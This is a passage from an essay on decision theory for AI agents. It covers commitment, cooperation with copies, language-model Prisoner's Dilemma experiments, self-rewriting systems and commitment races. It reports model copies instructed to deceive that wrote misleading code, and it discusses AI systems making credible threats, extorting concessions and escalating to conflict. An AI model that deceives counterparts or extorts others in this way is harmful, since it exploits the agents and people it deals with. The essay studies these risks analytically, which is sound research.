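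Cooperating is better if *q* is above two-thirds. But the test used strategies written for tournaments, and accuracy could be much lower for code designed to look cooperative.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten rounds, each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. The researchers told some copies to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. The deceptive copies tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to make much use of code designed to mislead, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents.

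The researchers then used the average scores to simulate which type would spread in a population. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive type could take over and remain stable. In a more complicated game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong ones, the plain payoff-maximisers always won.

These experiments show that models can write and interpret programs that serve as commitments, but the conditions were favorable because each side could read its opponent's code. Nobody formally verified what the code would do. The commitments were also binding for only one round, since both sides could rewrite their programs before the next.

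### Cooperating with copies

AI agents can sometimes cooperate without commitment. According to evidential decision theory, an agent that knows it is playing against an exact copy with the same information should cooperate, and can expect 2 instead of 0. If the copy is imperfect, the calculation is the same as for the imperfect reader, except that *q* is now the probability that both make the same choice. An evidential decision theorist cooperates if *q* is above two-thirds.

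A causal decision theorist accepts the calculation about the reader but not the one about the copy, because the code she submits influences what a reader concludes, while her choice doesn't influence what her copy does.

Kundu and colleagues described a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma to nine language models, told each model how similar its opponent was on a scale from 0% to 100%, and collected ten answers at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When they did, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

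The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it has no control over the other agent's separate decision. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven out of ten answers, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random at every level.

The models mostly said they cooperated because it was the best way to get a high payoff for themselves, not out of concern for the other player. But some trusted the score too much. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores even when they were random noise. An opponent who could fake a high score could therefore exploit such models, so they still need reliable information about their opponents.

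Recent models tend to favor one-boxing when asked directly about decision theory. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey from early 2026, reports that the major models would take one box in Newcomb's problem but would smoke in the case where a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, which is the combination of answers functional decision theory gives. According to the post about Kimi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as their preferred theory in 100 out of 100 answers. These answers may not predict how an agent will act when it has something to lose, because they are stated opinions and the models' training data probably included much of the debate.

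### The designer's choice

An AI agent that can't bind itself still has a designer, who chooses in advance how it will make decisions. Suppose someone builds a machine to take Eve's place. The designer can program it to take the first million pieces of apple and refuse the rest. The machine then doesn't need to be able to bind itself, because its designer has already bound it.

Standard decision theory recommends this design, because the designer makes one choice among programs, and the program that maximises expected utility at every piece is among the worst she could install. So she can agree with Arntzenius and colleagues about what it is rational for Eve to do and still refuse to build a machine that would do it.

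This is possible because "Which choice is rational?" and "Which system is it rational to build?" are different questions. MacAskill draws a similar distinction in his critique of functional decision theory, between a *criterion of rightness*, which defines what makes a choice rational, and a *decision procedure*, which an agent uses to choose. Philosophers usually propose causal decision theory as a criterion, whereas many researchers who want to build safe AI systems are looking for a procedure. A causal decision theorist may well agree with them that an AI system shouldn't always do what causal decision theory recommends.

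One could object that whether a decision is rational doesn't depend on whether it is made in a computer or a brain. That seems right, but the distinction applies to people too, as Parfit's story about the robber and the drug shows.

Choosing the procedure in advance doesn't solve the credibility problem. Suppose two companies each build an agent, the agents will meet once in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither company can inspect the other's product. Each company can fix its own agent's behaviour, but an agent that defects will earn 1 more than one that cooperates, whatever the rival has built. The companies therefore face the same dilemma as their agents. If both follow causal decision theory, both build agents that defect, and the agents earn nothing. An evidential decision theorist at one of the companies would build an agent that cooperates if she were more than two-thirds confident that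 her rival would make the same choice.

Designers may also settle these matters unintentionally. In the experiment with Kimi K2.6, the model played a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers generated 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

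If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperating answer scores about −0.07 on average and a defecting one about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens defection, even though each answer would score 1 if all of them cooperated and 0 if all of them defected. After training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory the correct theory. On 130 questions about decision theory, 24 of its answers switched from evidential to causal, and two switched the other way.

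The setting was very simplified, chosen to make the effect easy to observe, and the post gives no good estimate of how strong the effect would be in ordinary training. But the result shows that training can push a model towards a decision theory that nobody deliberately selected and that leaves the model worse off when it interacts with copies of itself.

### What a causal theorist gains by rewriting itself

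An AI system that can edit its own code could act as its own designer. Suppose such a system follows causal decision theory and will rewrite itself on Monday. It will later face two versions of Newcomb's problem. In the first, the predictor will examine the new code on Tuesday. In the second, the predictor examined the old code on Sunday and has already filled the boxes.

The system writes a rule that takes one box from the Tuesday predictor, whose prediction it can still influence, and both boxes from the Sunday predictor, whose prediction it can't. If the Sunday predictor foresaw this rule, she left the opaque box empty, and the system gets $1,000.

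A causal decision theorist that rewrites itself therefore becomes an agent that one-boxes only when the prediction depends causally on the rewrite, not an evidential or updateless decision theorist. People online sometimes call this agent "son of CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory.

The same goes for copies. If the system rewrites itself before copying itself, the new rule determines how all the copies behave, so it has reason to make them cooperate with each other. But rewriting itself doesn't change a copy that already exists, so it will write a rule that defects against that copy unless it can show the copy its new code. If the system rewrites itself on Monday, two copies that separate on Tuesday will cooperate, but two that separated on Sunday will not, even though they may be equally similar.

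Causal decision theorists can accept this difference, because the system can influence only the later copies. Others will find the difference arbitrary. An updateless system would treat the two predictors alike, but it would also have to make sacrifices that its critics find absurd, such as letting a blackmailer ruin it.

DiGiovanni grants that it can be reasonable to convince oneself of updateless decision theory in advance, because being convinced has good effects. He points out that this justification doesn't apply when there was never an earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one. Meacham's agent, whose choice was predicted before her birth, is in that position. So is an AI system that first runs after the predictor has made her prediction, unless its designer could still influence the prediction.

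### Which losses does the excuse cover?

The Binding Principle disregards bad results that arise only for agents who can't bind themselves. An AI system in Eve's position is such an agent, since it has no way to restrict its later choices. If nobody foresaw Satan's offers, Eve's excuse applies to the system as much as to her, and so do Meacham's objections. If the designer did foresee the offers, each of the system's choices may still be rational by standard theory, but its inability to stop no longer explains the whole loss, because the designer could have prevented it and, by standard theory, should have.

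The principle doesn't cover losses from not being believed. The table shows the most that each of two players of the same type can expect from the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. An opponent is "unrelated" if its choice isn't correlated with the player's.

| | Unrelated opponent | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, can't fix its choice | 0 | 0 |
| Causal, can fix its choice but not show it | 0 | 0 |
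| Causal, can fix its choice and show it | 2 | 2 |
| Evidential, can't fix its choice | 0 | 2 |

A causal decision theorist that can bind itself still loses here if it can't show that it has done so. That means the loss isn't limited to agents who can't bind themselves, so the principle as Meacham states it doesn't excuse the loss.

A defender could broaden the principle to cover agents who can't commit *credibly*, but that would be harder to justify. Meacham complained that giving Eve the ability to bind herself changes her decision problem, but that ability changes only what she can do. Making an agent's commitments credible also requires changing what the other side can see, and often how it responds.

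Against an unrelated opponent, "ought implies can" is enough to excuse standard theory, without the broader principle. An opponent who can't see the agent's code will defect anyway, so no rule would get the agent more than 0. Against an exact copy, that excuse fails for the causal theory, because two evidential decision theorists would get 2 each without committing to anything. Causal decision theorists can still reply that each copy did the best it could given what the other did, but that reply relies on their own standard for judging choices, not on the inability to commit.

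### Racing to commit

The excuse also assumes that the ability to commit would have helped. It often would help a single agent facing Satan or a predictor, but when several agents can all commit, the ability may make things worse.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes both the benefits and the dangers of being able to commit. Agents that can't trust one another miss out on beneficial deals, and the ability to commit is a natural remedy. But the same ability lets an agent make credible threats, extort concessions and shift risks onto others. An agent can also commit itself to something too generous and too rigid. The paper's example is the restaurant chain Red Lobster's "Endless Shrimp" offer, which some people blamed for the chain's bankruptcy.

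A forum post called *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care only about consequences will hurry to commit. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one of them visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other does best to swerve. An agent who always responds sensibly to the situation will therefore give way to anyone who commits first, which gives others a reason to commit early. Who learns of the other's commitment while still free to respond to it matters more than who acts first.

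If both drivers throw out their steering wheels before seeing whether the other has, they crash. The post describes a subtler version with two advanced AI systems. Each decides early on to punish anyone who bullies it, but they define bullying slightly differently. Years later they meet and end up in an all-out war.

An invented example shows how this could happen between reasonable agents. Two systems must divide 100 hours of computing time. System A could use all 100, but B has a use for only 50. Each values every hour it can use equally, and if they don't agree, neither gets any. Two well-known rules for fair bargaining give different answers:

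- The *Nash bargaining solution* maximises the product of the two sides' gains. It gives 50 hours to each.
- The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. It gives A about 67 hours and B about 33, which is two-thirds of what each could use.

If A has committed to rejecting anything less than its share under the second rule, and B to rejecting anything less than its share under the first, their demands total about 117 hours. Only 100 are available, so both get nothing. They could have avoided this by both adopting the same rule, or by making no commitments and splitting the difference.

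The post argues that even intelligent agents might not foresee this and choose better commitments, because taking longer to think risks letting another agent commit first. All of them would benefit if everyone waited until they knew more, but each benefits from committing first. The post also argues that even if ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, they may be more common among AI systems, because people can't make lifelong commitments at will, whereas an AI system might only need to alter its code.

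Updateless agents aren't exempt. The post compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and an agent who does this early is still ignorant of much that matters. Its author once resolved to be updateless and is now glad that the resolution couldn't really bind him.

The post gives no evidence about how often such races would occur, and describes its claims as strong but weakly held. The obstacles that stop today's language models from making credible promises also stop them from making credible threats. But those obstacles may shrink, and the computing-time example requires nothing unusual. Schwarz described a single agent who would do worse if she could bind herself. Giving several agents that power can leave all of them worse off, and an inability to commit would not explain their losses.
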